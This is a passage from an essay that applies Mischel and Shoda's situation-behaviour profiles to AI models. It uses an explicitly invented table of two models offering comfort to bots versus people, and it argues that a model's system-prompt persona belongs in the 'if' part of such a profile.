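Mischel and Yuichi Shoda later studied children at a summer camp, where observers recorded how each child reacted to particular events, such as teasing by another child or a warning from an adult. Two children could be equally aggressive on average but in different situations. These "if this situation, then that behavior" profiles were partly stable over time, so a person's variation across situations can itself be part of their character.

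An invented example shows what this would mean for two models:

| | Offers comfort when another bot breaks down | Offers comfort when a person is sad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Model B | 20% | 80% | 50% |

On average, the models would look equally comforting, but on a server with many unstable bots, only A would look comforting. If both rows recurred on unrelated servers, the difference between them would belong to the models, even though each model's behavior changes greatly with the situation. Such profiles also make it more practical to treat character as a whole pattern of responses, since a researcher can test a few dozen types of situation but not every possible context.

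A child at camp remembers yesterday's quarrel, so a stable profile may partly reflect a continuing relationship. A model instance in a new channel, with no stored notes, has no such memory. If a model's profile recurs across such instances on servers with different prompts, it is better evidence of what training put into the model than a child's profile is of temperament. But a system prompt can give a model the persona of a vampire or a hotel clerk, and no ordinary situation changes a child that much. The "if" part of a model's profile therefore has to include the persona as well as the event, as in "if it presents its default persona and another bot breaks down, then it offers comfort".
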